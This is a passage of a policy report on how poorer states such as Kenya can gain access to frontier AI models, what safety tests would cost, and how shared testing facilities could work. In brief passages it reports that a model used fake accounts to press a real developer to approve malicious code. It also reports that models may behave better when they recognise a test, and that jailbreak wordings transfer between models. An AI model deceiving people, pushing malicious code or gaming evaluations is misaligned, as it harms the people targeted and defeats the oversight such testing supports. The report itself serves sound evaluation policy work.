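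A summary of test results can leave a lot open, as the case of Claude Mythos 5 suggests. Anthropic reported at launch that an automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour such as deception, similar to that of an earlier model. But *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that during an evaluation by AISI, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. The tests were different, so the results don't contradict each other, but someone who had read only the launch announcement would have had little reason to expect the second result.

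Paid black-box access lets a state test the product its citizens use, in their own languages. But it tests the model and the developer's safeguards together, so a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks a dangerous ability. Anthropic released one underlying model both as Fable 5, which has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and as Mythos 5, which has those safeguards lifted. If Fable 5 refuses to write attack code, the underlying model may still be able to write it for anyone who gets around the safeguards.

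A paid service can also become unavailable in the middle of a test. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 over national security risks, and the company suspended public access (The News International, *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations*, 2026). The restrictions also covered Fable 5 and essentially banned foreign users from both models, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Both models were back by 1 July, and Fable 5 had a new filter. A foreign institute testing Fable 5 would have lost access for nearly three weeks, and its results from early June might not have applied to the version that returned.

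### Access without safeguards, and before release

To learn what a model can do, an evaluator needs a version that doesn't refuse requests. Anthropic offers one, Mythos 5.1, but limits direct access to vetted people and organisations. For its successor, Mythos 5.2, an organisation must apply through a cybersecurity or life sciences programme, or use the model through a security product for large customers, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

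Mythos 5.2 costs the same as the safeguarded version, Fable 5.2, so price wouldn't keep a poorer state out, but eligibility rules might. For example, an institute that wants to study mobile-money fraud does not clearly fit either programme. It would also need cybersecurity specialists to use the model well and isolated computers to keep the model away from real targets.

Access before release mainly changes what a state can do with a result. If Kenyan testers find that a model will impersonate a phone company in Kiswahili, the developer can fix the problem before any customer loses money. The developer may also make other changes before launch, so the testers should repeat some of their questions on the finished product. Short notice may be harder for a small institute to manage than the testing. If a developer offers ten days of access at a few days' notice, the institute can't easily find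 translators and reviewers for five languages.

Even with all of this access, an evaluator who only observes a model's behaviour may not be able to explain it. In an Anthropic assessment, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of simulation runs and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved them, or they may have been better at recognising a test. Either would lower the score, but only the first suggests that the models would also behave better outside the test.

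### White-box access and open weights

White-box access might help settle that disagreement. An evaluator who can see a model's internal activity could look for a pattern that appears when the model recognises a test, suppress it, and run the test again. If the rate of harmful actions went back up from 30% to 80%, better training would be an unlikely explanation for the earlier drop. If the rate stayed at 30%, the evaluator would have some evidence that the improvement was real, though the search could have missed the relevant pattern.

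*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) argues that to find hidden weaknesses, outside evaluators need controlled access to a model's internals and to information about the source of its training data. Few institutes could use such access alone, because it requires specialists who can interpret a model's internals. Developers are also reluctant to let the weights of a leading model leave their own systems.

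Anyone can get white-box access to a model with open weights without asking permission. The developer can't take back a downloaded copy, so an institute can rerun the same version years later. It can also remove the safeguards, retrain the model or study its internals. This makes open models the best material for training new evaluators, who can practise every step of a test on them. Open models are also worth testing because local companies build products on them.

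The results apply only to the model tested, and even a closed model from the same company may behave differently. In the AfriGuard study, Google's downloadable Gemma 4 31B was about as safe as its commercial Gemini 3.6 Flash in English, but scored 14 points lower in African languages. An institute that had tested only Gemma and assumed Gemini was similar would have underestimated Gemini's safety in the languages it cared most about. With another pair of models, the same assumption could lead it to overestimate the commercial model's safety.

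Closed products can differ from open ones in size, training data, filters and hidden instructions, and an outsider usually can't tell which of these caused a difference in test results. Evaluators can still apply the test questions and skills they developed on open models to closed ones. Attacks sometimes transfer too, so a wording that gets past an open model's safeguards is worth trying on a closed one through paid access.

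### A developer's records

Some claims are about the company rather than the model. A developer may say that it tested a model for fraud risks before launch, or that it delays a release when a test goes badly. A state can check these claims only by examining the developer's records and talking to its staff.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators and the developer agree in advance on access to the systems, information and staff that a review needs. Otherwise the developer could restrict access once the evaluators found something worrying. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier labs, describes outside assessments that can confirm the developer's own evaluations or safety claims (2025). An assessor could do this by repeating a test or reviewing how the developer ran it.

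A review of method takes little computing power, which should suit a poorer state. But it takes experienced auditors, and a foreign company has little reason to share its records with a small market unless a larger one already requires it to. The records may also be incomplete, and they can't show how a model would respond to a question nobody has asked it.

### Whether a lower-resource institute could meet AEF-1

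AEF-1 is a standard published in 2025 by the AI Evaluator Forum, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent outside evaluations. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, an evaluator needs:

- technical access that allows open-ended questions at the least, and ideally access to the model's internals
- enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests
- enough time for a thorough assessment
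- control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results.

It also expects evaluators to be open about their methods.

An institute in Nairobi could meet most of these conditions for a product already on sale. It could buy access like any other customer, take as long as it liked, choose its own questions and publish what it found. It would need little computing power of its own for language tests, because the developer's machines run the model.

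An evaluator who sends a model thousands of requests about phishing looks like a criminal, so the developer may close the account. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that people who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, which has led to calls for a "safe harbour" to protect them. Written permission from the developer would solve the problem but would also give the developer some say over who may test.

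The institute would probably lack the time and control it needs to test models before release, because the developer decides when access starts and on what conditions. Agent tests would strain its computing budget.

Adan and colleagues measured eight projects with an African evaluator against AEF-1, and none documents all the conditions. They note that few academic evaluations anywhere would document them all, so this is weaker evidence of an African problem than it sounds. Sunbird and SAfriSenti came closest, and lack of money limited them more than provider restrictions did.

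AEF-1 also applies to one evaluation at a time, so an institute could meet it this year and lack the resources to evaluate next year's models. Adan and colleagues describe Kenya's institute as having a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but no computing power of its own. That seems generous, since the government was still proposing to create the institute in July 2026.

### What a language test would cost

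Suppose the institute wants to show that a chatbot gives harmful answers to fewer than one in 1,000 requests in each of five languages. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, or roughly *e*<sup>−*np*</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So if no failure appears, the institute can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, it needs 3,000 trials in each language, or 15,000 altogether.

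At 2,000 tokens a trial, the test uses 30 million tokens. TrustList lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The budget below assumes that a quarter of the tokens are input, that two people read every answer, that each takes three minutes, and that an hour of their time costs $10.

| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model fees | 30 million tokens | $960 |
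| First reader | 750 hours | $7,500 |
| Second reader | 750 hours | $7,500 |
| Total | | $15,960 |

Human checking makes up 94% of the cost. The wage and the reading speed are guesses, but at that speed the readers would cost more than the model at any wage above 64 cents an hour. A model that reasons at length might produce ten times as much output, which would raise fees to about $9,000, still less than the readers cost. Translation would widen the gap, because checking 3,000 prompts in four languages at two minutes each takes 400 hours and costs another $4,000.

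An automated judge can save money only if the institute knows what share of failures the judge misses. If the judge catches half of them, the institute needs twice as many trials (30,000) to get the same bound. Model fees rise to $1,920, and the judge's fees add about $480 at the same input price. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of answers, two people have to read those 1,500 answers, which costs $1,500.

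They also have to measure the judge's catch rate. About 100 real failures per language would be enough to estimate that rate to within ten percentage points. If the institute collects them from a weaker model that fails one time in five, the two readers have to check 2,500 answers in all, which costs $2,500. The total is then about $6,400, well under half the cost of reading everything, and over 60% of it still pays for human work.

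The saving depends on the judge catching as large a share of failures in the new model as in the weaker one. The judge in Japan's multilingual test caught about half of one model's failures but only 37% of the other's. If it caught only 37% of the new model's failures, the 6,000 trials per language would support a bound of 0.14% on the failure rate, so the institute would have claimed a slightly lower bound than its tests supported.

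A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the bound to about 0.16%. If the institute wants to be 95% confident that all five bounds hold at once, it needs about 4,600 trials per language. The trials also have to be independent, so 30 rewordings of 100 questions don't count as 3,000 trials. The bound covers only requests like the ones in the test, so it is little assurance against a fraudster who spends a day looking for the one wording that works.

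Testing agents costs more in computing than in staff. Five attempts at one of the Network's cybersecurity tasks can use 12.5 million tokens, which would cost $100 to $500 at Fable 5.2's prices. At that rate, the 40 tasks in Cybench would cost $4,000 to $20,000. Staff have far less to read because a program can check whether the agent solved each task. A poorer institute therefore has a good reason to begin with language tests, where its main expense is people who speak the language.

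The French institute's 2026 advice, as summarised by AISI, is to start from a decision and test lightly first. Following it would make the first test even smaller. With 300 trials per language, the institute could get a 1% bound on the failure rate for about $1,600. If the true rate were 1%, the test would find at least one failure 95% of the time, and a regulator who wanted a rate below 0.1% could stop after finding one. Only a model that passed would need the longer test. If the regulator can't refuse or restrict the product whatever the result, the money is probably better spent elsewhere.

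Three hundred trials would also be enough to check some of developers' claims. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5's new filter blocks the technique that led to the US restrictions "in over 99% of cases". An institute could test this at little cost if it were given the technique.

### Which governments have access

The American and British institutes have had the most access to unreleased models. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that covered major new models before and after release. Its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is tasked with developing ways to measure and improve the security of AI systems and with helping industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST. The British institute has also typically tested new models before release,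 though developers had no legal duty to provide them. Adan and colleagues point out that the terms of such agreements are generally not public, so outsiders can't tell what the developers may veto.

AISI's access to new models may not be secure. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI for testing, although similar American organisations received it. Kelly, citing the Financial Times, says this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out. The change was puzzling because, as eWeek notes, AISI had been able to test Mythos 5 even while that model was restricted to selected American organisations.

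Three weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies to let American authorities test the models before sharing them with AISI, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. The White House also wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

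The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Most of this account comes from unnamed sources, and the companies did not respond to requests for comment.

Some labs had told the Centre for Future Generations that they cooperated with AISI because of the quality of its work. That quality presumably didn't fall in September 2026 and recover in October. A foreign government can take away access that an institute has earned through skill. Kenya has much less to offer Washington than Britain does, so it should expect its access to be less secure.

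Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview generally because its capabilities had increased so much, and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. AISI seems to have been among its testers, since Mythos 5.1 was reportedly the first Anthropic model it did not test. It is less clear which other governments received it.

According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Mythos 5.2 came out in November with a system card that included a report by METR, an American non-profit evaluator. A small private organisation with the right skills and connections can therefore get closer access to a leading model than most governments can.

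The EU is trying to turn access into a legal right. Its AI Act mentions access through online interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Draft rules would specify that this includes the weights, the machines that host the model, and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, supports the draft partly because it would reduce the risk of long court battles over what the Commission may see. A developer would find it harder to withdraw access required by law than access it gave voluntarily. However, the right would belong to the Commission and would not let Kenya or India test models.

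Kenya could ask Anthropic for early access to test new models in Kiswahili, since their September declaration covers research and safety.

### The case for narrow access

Developers have reasonable grounds for limiting evaluators' access. Every extra copy of a model's weights is another that someone could steal. Details of how a company trained its model would be valuable to a competitor, and evaluators sometimes move between institutes and labs, as AISI's early recruits did. A version of the model without safeguards could also help a criminal who got an evaluator's password.

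AISI's test of Mythos 5 shows that testing also carries a risk of accidents. AISI, one of the best-funded institutes in the world, gave the model enough freedom to approach a real person with malicious code. The person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. eWeek reports that Anthropic then paused some external cybersecurity evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring. A less experienced institute might have noticed the problem later. But Anthropic acknowledged failures in security controls as well as in the model's behaviour, and its wider review covered other security tests that had involved real systems. The incident is therefore a better argument for isolating dangerous tests, whoever runs them, than for letting only developers run them.

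The security objections also apply much more to some kinds of access than to others. The British security think tank RUSI (2026), in a project supported by Google, compares the risks of different types of access and proposes shared access tiers. Under such a system, a state that wants to ask a model 3,000 questions about fraud wouldn't have to meet the security requirements for handling model weights. It could get early black-box access through an account that logs every request and expires after a month.

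For deeper access, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests controls such as company-managed devices, background checks, time limits and escorted sessions. Secure shared sites could serve a similar purpose. These controls lower the risk of theft, but they can give the developer too much power over the evaluators' work. For example, a company that manages an evaluator's laptop may be able to read the notes on it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy as much as developers do, because otherwise nobody can fully trust their independence or their results.

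The cheapest alternative is for the developer to run the test on the state's behalf. Kenya, for example, would write the prompts, Anthropic or OpenAI would run them on an unreleased model, and Kenyan reviewers would score the answers. The weights would stay with the company, and Kenya would not need its own processors. However, Kenya would have to trust that the company had used the right model and returned every answer, and the company would see the questions.

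Kenya could limit both problems. It could send the company only half of its questions before release and keep the rest secret. When the product went on sale, Kenya could run both halves through ordinary paid access. If the model did much better on the half the company had already seen, Kenya would have reason to suspect that the company had trained on those questions. If the model's answers to that half were worse than in the first run, the company would have to explain what it had changed before launch.

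## Shared testing facilities and reliance on other states' results

A state that can't afford to test models alone can share testing software, test sets, computing power and model access, or finished results with others. Software is the easiest to share because another copy costs nothing. Relying on someone else's finished results saves the most money but requires the most trust.

### What states share now

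The UK's AISI gives away Inspect, the testing software that India's ministry used. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes it as a library for measuring a model's knowledge, reasoning and ability to act autonomously. According to UK AISI, governments, companies and academics use Inspect, and hundreds of users have contributed to it. In June 2026 UK AISI also released an engineering playbook with parts of the code behind its own evaluations. Free software is of little use, however, to a ministry whose staff have no time to run it. Singapore has a similar tool, Moonshot, which it ran for the other participants in the joint tests.

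Researchers share test sets too. Masakhane built AfroBench from 22 existing datasets, and the Lacuna Fund, which helped pay for another African test, requires its grantees to publish their data. Any state can use a public test, but developers can also train on it. States could share a private pool of questions, which would stay useful for longer, though each new member would increase the risk of a leak.

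Computing power and model access are much scarcer. African projects have mostly obtained them from companies on short terms. Amazon's research credits, for example, last 12 months. Adan and colleagues found no documented research programme at Cassava Technologies, a pan-African technology company.

Completed evaluation results are plentiful but hard to rely on. An official in Nairobi can read a joint-test report or a developer's system card, but there seems to be no agreement on when one state should accept another's result or who must answer questions about it.

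Some regional work exists, but most of it concerns AI systems already in use rather than frontier models. GobLab, at a Chilean university, has assessed bias and transparency in more than a dozen public-sector models since 2021. The Inter-American Development Bank adopted an ethics check for AI projects as a standing internal tool. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that Germany's development agency, GIZ, funded 13 assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific and published the method. Their organisation carried out the assessments. In South-East Asia, Singapore comes closest to being a regional testing centre, but it ran the multilingual test, which included Malay, for a worldwide network.

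### The case for a regional institute

*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) argues for a safety institute under the African Union. Orembo sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy. Africa's 54 countries differ widely in institutions and infrastructure, and most could not build a sophisticated evaluator on their own, so a regional institute would pool the few specialists they have. Orembo also wants to involve civil society groups, because they often see harm before it appears in official records.

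Shared languages strengthen the case for sharing testing facilities. A Kiswahili test written in Nairobi is also useful in Dar es Salaam, so the two governments don't each need to pay for one. A bloc of states would probably also have more leverage over developers.

But the African Union is slow to set up shared agencies. Its members adopted the treaty for an African Medicines Agency in February 2019, and the agency began operating in October 2025. AI companies would replace several generations of models in that time. A few governments with a shared language and existing technical staff could start shared testing sooner under a simple agreement and let others join later.

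### How other fields share testing

Accreditation, laboratory testing, medicines regulation and nuclear monitoring all have arrangements that spare poorer states from doing everything themselves.

| Arrangement | Who governs | Who pays | How a poor member can challenge a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SADCAS, southern Africa's accreditation service | An assembly with representatives from the states it serves | Mostly its customers, through fees | Appeal, or have another laboratory repeat the test |
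| African reliance laboratories (pilot) | A European medicines-quality body runs the project | European grant | Repeat the test, if it has the equipment |
| African Medicines Agency | States that have ratified its treaty | Member states and donors | Reach a different national decision |
| Nuclear test-ban organisation (CTBTO) | All 187 signatories | Member states | Analyse the raw data |

SADCAS serves 14 countries and checks laboratories and certifiers rather than products. Its assessors examine whether a laboratory is competent under an international standard, and a committee then decides whether to accredit it. Accreditation bodies elsewhere recognise SADCAS's certificates, so a laboratory in Malawi can show foreign buyers that its measurements can be trusted. By March 2025, SADCAS had a staff of 23 and had accredited 336 facilities, according to its *2024/25 Annual Report* (2026). Its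 income was 42.5 million pula (about $3 million), of which only 15% came from governments and other grants, a share that has been as high as 39%.

Donors may matter more than the 15% suggests. Medical laboratories hold half of the accreditations, and SADCAS credits much of this to its work with health ministries and their funding partners. If a donor pays a clinic's accreditation fee, the money counts as fee income. Still, SADCAS is a rare example of a shared body in a poor region that earns most of its income from the services it sells. SARDC, a southern African research centre, calls SADCAS the first multi-country accreditation body in the world and notes that West Africa, the Gulf and the Caribbean have studied it as a model.

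An AI version of SADCAS would be cheap, because accreditors don't need to run models, but it would have almost nobody to accredit. SADCAS has hundreds of customers, while published AI audits are still very rare in the Global South. Accreditation already exists for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that nearly all the bodies offering it are in rich countries, and that the standard covers an organisation's procedures rather than how its systems behave.

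Countries can go further through mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's laboratory results without repeating the work. This makes sense only if both laboratories would get the same answer from the same sample, so accreditors use proficiency tests, in which several laboratories measure identical material. The Network's 2024 pilot, in which three institutes got different maths scores from the same model, amounted to a proficiency test for AI institutes. Institutes that plan to accept each other's scores should repeat that exercise regularly and with harder material.

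African medicines laboratories are only starting to rely on other countries' test results. The European Medicines Agency's *African Medicines Agency (African Union)* describes a pilot, due to finish in 2027, that would let national laboratories accept one another's quality-control data. The pilot has no published results yet.

### Reliance in medicines regulation

Reliance is looser than mutual recognition. A regulator uses another regulator's assessment of a drug, in whole or in part, but remains responsible for its own decision. It therefore needs to know which regulators' assessments are sound. WHO helps by rating regulators on a maturity scale. Level three, the second highest, is the usual target in Africa. In WHO's African region, the number of regulators at that level rose from two in 2018 to seven in 2025, according to WHO Regional Office for Africa (2025). Sathguru's *Africa's Regulatory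 Transformation*, a consultancy's blog post, counts ten by August 2026, including Egypt, which WHO places in another region. The level-three regulators also have a framework for relying on each other, which GIZ's *African Medicines Agency Debuts at the African Union Summit* says the agency helped to set up.

AI institutes have no comparable rating. A Kenyan official can guess that AISI's cybersecurity tests are good, since AISI is well funded and experienced, but would have little evidence for judging the tests of a new institute elsewhere.

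The African Medicines Agency is meant to organise this expertise. Its head, Delese Mimi Darko, says in *Africa's New Medicines Regulator Wants to be More than Another Approval Channel* (Adepoju, 2026) that Africa has the experts but coordinates them badly. Staff from national regulators sit on the agency's technical committees, and the level-three regulators will do much of the early work. The agency concentrates on vaccines, complex products and other products important to public health, and leaves drugs such as paracetamol to national regulators.

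The African Medicines Agency's predecessor ran a two-year pilot in which African experts assessed 21 medicines. They listed 12 as acceptable across the continent, two were rejected, and the other seven dropped out. The committees were evidently willing to reject medicines, but the European Medicines Agency paid for ten of the assessments, and the Gates Foundation co-funded the pilot. The new agency aims to be financially self-reliant by 2030 but has not published a detailed budget, according to Health Policy Watch's *Call for 24 Countries to Ratify African Medicines Agency Treaty 'Without Delay'*.

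A poor member can reject the agency's advice because its national regulator still makes the decision, but it may struggle to justify the rejection if it has nobody who can find a flaw in the assessment. The assessment also doesn't show whether the pills in a country's pharmacies are the ones the experts assessed. The WHO Regional Office for Africa reports that only 25 of its 47 countries regularly check all medical products on the market. An AI regulator would have the same problem if a developer changed a model after a foreign institute tested it.

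### Raw data for every member

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) gives members a much stronger basis for disagreement. Its stations monitor for explosions underground, underwater and in the atmosphere, and sample the air for radioactive material. They send their readings to a data centre in Vienna, which analyses them and passes both the raw data and its findings to member states. A government that doubts the findings can reanalyse the data. The organisation supplies national data centres with the software to do this, called "NDC in a box".

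The treaty has not entered into force, because nine of the 44 states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. Its monitoring system already works, however, and detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. The data centre narrowed the location of the first test to an area of 880 square kilometres and that of the last to 109, according to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). The estimate improved partly because new stations had been added and partly because the last explosion was larger.

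Once the treaty is in force, any member could ask another to explain a suspicious event and get an answer within 48 hours. It could also use the monitoring data to request an on-site inspection, which the organisation's executive council would have to approve. Under CTBTO's treaty text, the council could penalise a member for an abusive request. A small country that doubted a result would at least have a formal way to seek an investigation.

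However, many small countries can't use the data they are entitled to. In 2025, 34 of the 187 signatories had no access to it, and some that did made little use of it. A programme that began in 2022 has helped 17 states set up or revive national data centres and given equipment to 19, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The treaty opened for signature in 1996, so building this capacity has taken a long time even with free data and training.

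For AI, the closest thing to raw data is the full set of transcripts from a test, along with the model's settings and the scoring instructions. Sending these to every member would cost very little. Members could then rescore the answers, and a finance ministry could check whether the lead institute had misunderstood a mobile-money scam. Some transcripts, for example those containing working attack code, could not go to every member.

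The comparison with nuclear monitoring fails because outsiders can detect a nuclear explosion from ground shaking without the responsible government's cooperation, but they can't measure a closed AI model unless its developer lets them use it. Members of an AI data centre could share whatever access they had, but they would still depend on developers to grant it.

### What ten states would save

Suppose ten states each need engineers, processors, a secure site and agreements with developers, which together cost $10 million a year no matter how many states share them. The figure is invented, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the average budget of the existing safety institutes at about the same amount. Each state also spends $1 million on tests of its own languages and services.

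| Yearly cost, in millions | Each state works alone | Ten states share |
|---|---|---|
| Central facility, per state | 10 | 1 |
| Local testing, per state | 1 | 1 |
| Total per state | 11 | 2 |
| Total for all ten | 110 | 20 |

For a poor state, the main benefit of sharing a testing facility is access to one it would otherwise not have. Sharing saves 90 million, or 82%, but states would not have spent most of that money. India, which is far richer than most lower-resource states, allocated only about 2 million to AI trust and safety.

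That gain is easily lost if members stop paying. If each state can afford 2 million in total, it has 1 million left for the centre after paying for local tests, which covers the centre's annual cost of 10 million only if all ten states pay. If one stops, the others owe 1.11 million each, and if three stop, the rest owe 1.43 million each. Some of them will then have to leave, which raises the bill again for those that stay. A richer group could absorb the increase, but a poor one would need a reserve, a donor or a smaller facility. A facility costing 7 million a year would need only seven paying members.

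Missed payments are common. The CTBTO reports that only 104 of the test-ban treaty's 187 signatories had paid their 2025 contributions in full by the end of that year. It had collected about 84% of the money due, down from about 94% or 95% a year earlier. Some of the rest may arrive late, but an institute has to pay its staff on time.

States also have a reason to stop paying. If the institute publishes everything, a member that leaves saves 1 million a year and can still read the results. The African Medicines Agency deals with this by reserving the benefits of its central approvals for states that have ratified its treaty. Darko admitted to Adepoju that this has a drawback, since outbreaks cross the borders of countries that haven't ratified. Online fraud also crosses borders, so an AI institute could send urgent warnings to everyone and reserve custom tests for paying members.

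The table is also based on the assumption that all ten states want the same things from the centre. If their priorities differ and the centre has the staff for five big projects a year, each member gets its first choice about every other year, and perhaps less often if the largest contributor insists on going first. If a government waits two years for a Wolof test, the chatbot it was worried about may no longer exist by then.

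A shared facility concentrates jobs and experience in the host country, whose government also controls the visas and customs clearance that every other member depends on. In February 2025 Sri Lanka told the test-ban organisation that it could no longer host a large inspection exercise planned for that year. The exercise moved to Namibia and was delayed until 2026. Moving an institute with processors and a secure laboratory would be much harder. Members could limit the damage by keeping copies of all the tests and transcripts in their own countries.

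### Which results apply in other countries

A dangerous capability doesn't depend on where the user is, so Zambia would learn very little by paying to repeat AISI's cybersecurity tests on the same version of the model. It should still check that the version is the same, with the same tools and safeguards. Both institutes could run a short, agreed set of questions, which would catch some differences at little cost.

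A state can more safely rely on a finding that a model can do something dangerous than on a finding that it can't. If testers get a model to break into a practice network, the model will have the same ability when it is used in another country, such as Zambia. If they fail, they may have used a poor prompt or stopped too early, and a state that relies on their result takes on that uncertainty. Findings about safeguards may not apply in another country, because safeguards can vary by language.

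Other results depend much more on where people use the model. Orembo distinguishes model risks, which come from what a model can do, from deployment risks, which come from how institutions use it. A credit-scoring system might shut informal workers out of loans, or an automated welfare system might give people no way to appeal. Orembo also cites a UN scientific panel's finding that machine translation had mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides. A model could pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still cause any of these harms.

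A system can behave identically in two countries and be useful in only one. In their assessments, Galdon Clavell and Magaard found a pattern of claims of good performance that no longer held once they considered how common the condition was. Suppose hospital software catches 90% of patients who are getting dangerously worse and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 10% of patients are getting worse, then out of every 1,000 patients it raises 90 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so two-thirds of its alarms are right. If only 1% are getting worse, it raises nine correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so only 15% are right. Nurses would soon ignore it. A foreign laboratory could not discover this without knowing what share of the local patients were getting worse.

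Local work can be small. The Barcelona team adapted its ultrasound model using scans from a few local patients. Adan and colleagues report that the adapted model then scored above 0.98 on the African data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The copyright and mobile-money tasks in the joint tests showed that law and fraud need local testers too. A poor state should therefore rely on others for tests of dangerous capabilities and spend most of its own money on testing languages, local fraud and the systems its public services use. It can't count on the existing institutes to test those public-service systems. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the institutes focus on frontier models and have no mandate to monitor systems already in use.

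### Conditions for a fair shared facility

Adan and colleagues drew up a set of conditions for joint tests and access programmes after studying what each member did in the Network's exercises:

- Every participant gets model access and computing power directly, and not only through the lead institute's platform.
- Every participant leads at least one type of harm or group of tasks, including the scoring.
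- The terms of access are in writing and last for several years.
- Participants may publish separately and keep using the data and tools they helped to build.

They also want tasks to reflect local risks and automated judges to be checked in every language. They judge that Kenya's part in the agent test failed the condition on direct access and partly met those on leadership, local relevance, and publication and reuse. The public record doesn't show Kenya's terms of access.

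Direct access is cheap for a model already on sale, since ten institutes asking 100 questions each pay the same in total as one asking 1,000. Giving every member its own processors would bring back much of the cost that sharing was meant to remove. A facility could instead give each member a login and a guaranteed share of the machines, so that members could start and stop their own tests. This would fall somewhat short of what Adan and colleagues ask for, because the host could still switch the machines off.

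Security is a bigger obstacle for unreleased models and those without safeguards. Each institute with access is another place from which someone could steal a password. Sending members' staff to one secure site would be safer and would let newcomers learn from experienced evaluators, but it would be of little use to an institute with three employees that can't spare any of them for a month.

Leading a strand takes little hardware but a lot of specialists' time. If all ten members led one every year, the facility would have ten sets of scoring rules to maintain. Members could take turns, with three leading strands each year and using common software. There is no good security reason to stop Kenya from leading the work on fraud. Tests for biological weapons do raise security concerns, because writing the questions can require dangerous knowledge, and few people in any country should write them.

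Written terms are the easiest condition to meet, and donors can evidently commit for several years, as the European grant for the African Medicines Agency now runs from 2023 to January 2029. The terms would need to cover a developer's future models, since an agreement about one model is of no use once the company retires it. They would still not protect members from government restrictions. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, a contract with the company would not have preserved a foreign institute's access.

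The right to rerun a test also depends on the model still being available. For closed models, members can keep the questions and transcripts but not the model itself, so a facility should include at least one downloadable model in each exercise. The right to publish conflicts more directly with security. Members could publish scores and methods immediately but hold back dangerous details and most of the questions. If a host or developer wants to delay publishing a finding while a problem is fixed, the agreement should set a deadline, such as 90 days. Without a deadline, either could cite security to withhold an embarrassing result indefinitely.

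Adan and colleagues derived these conditions from documents, and no facility has tried all of them. The test-ban organisation's experience suggests that good terms may not be enough, since dozens of its members are entitled to the data but cannot use it. The Network could check this at little expense in its next joint test if Singapore gave Kenya a login to Moonshot, enough computing time for the Kiswahili tasks, and the lead on scoring fraud. The next grant should pay for staff if nobody in Nairobi has time to use the login.
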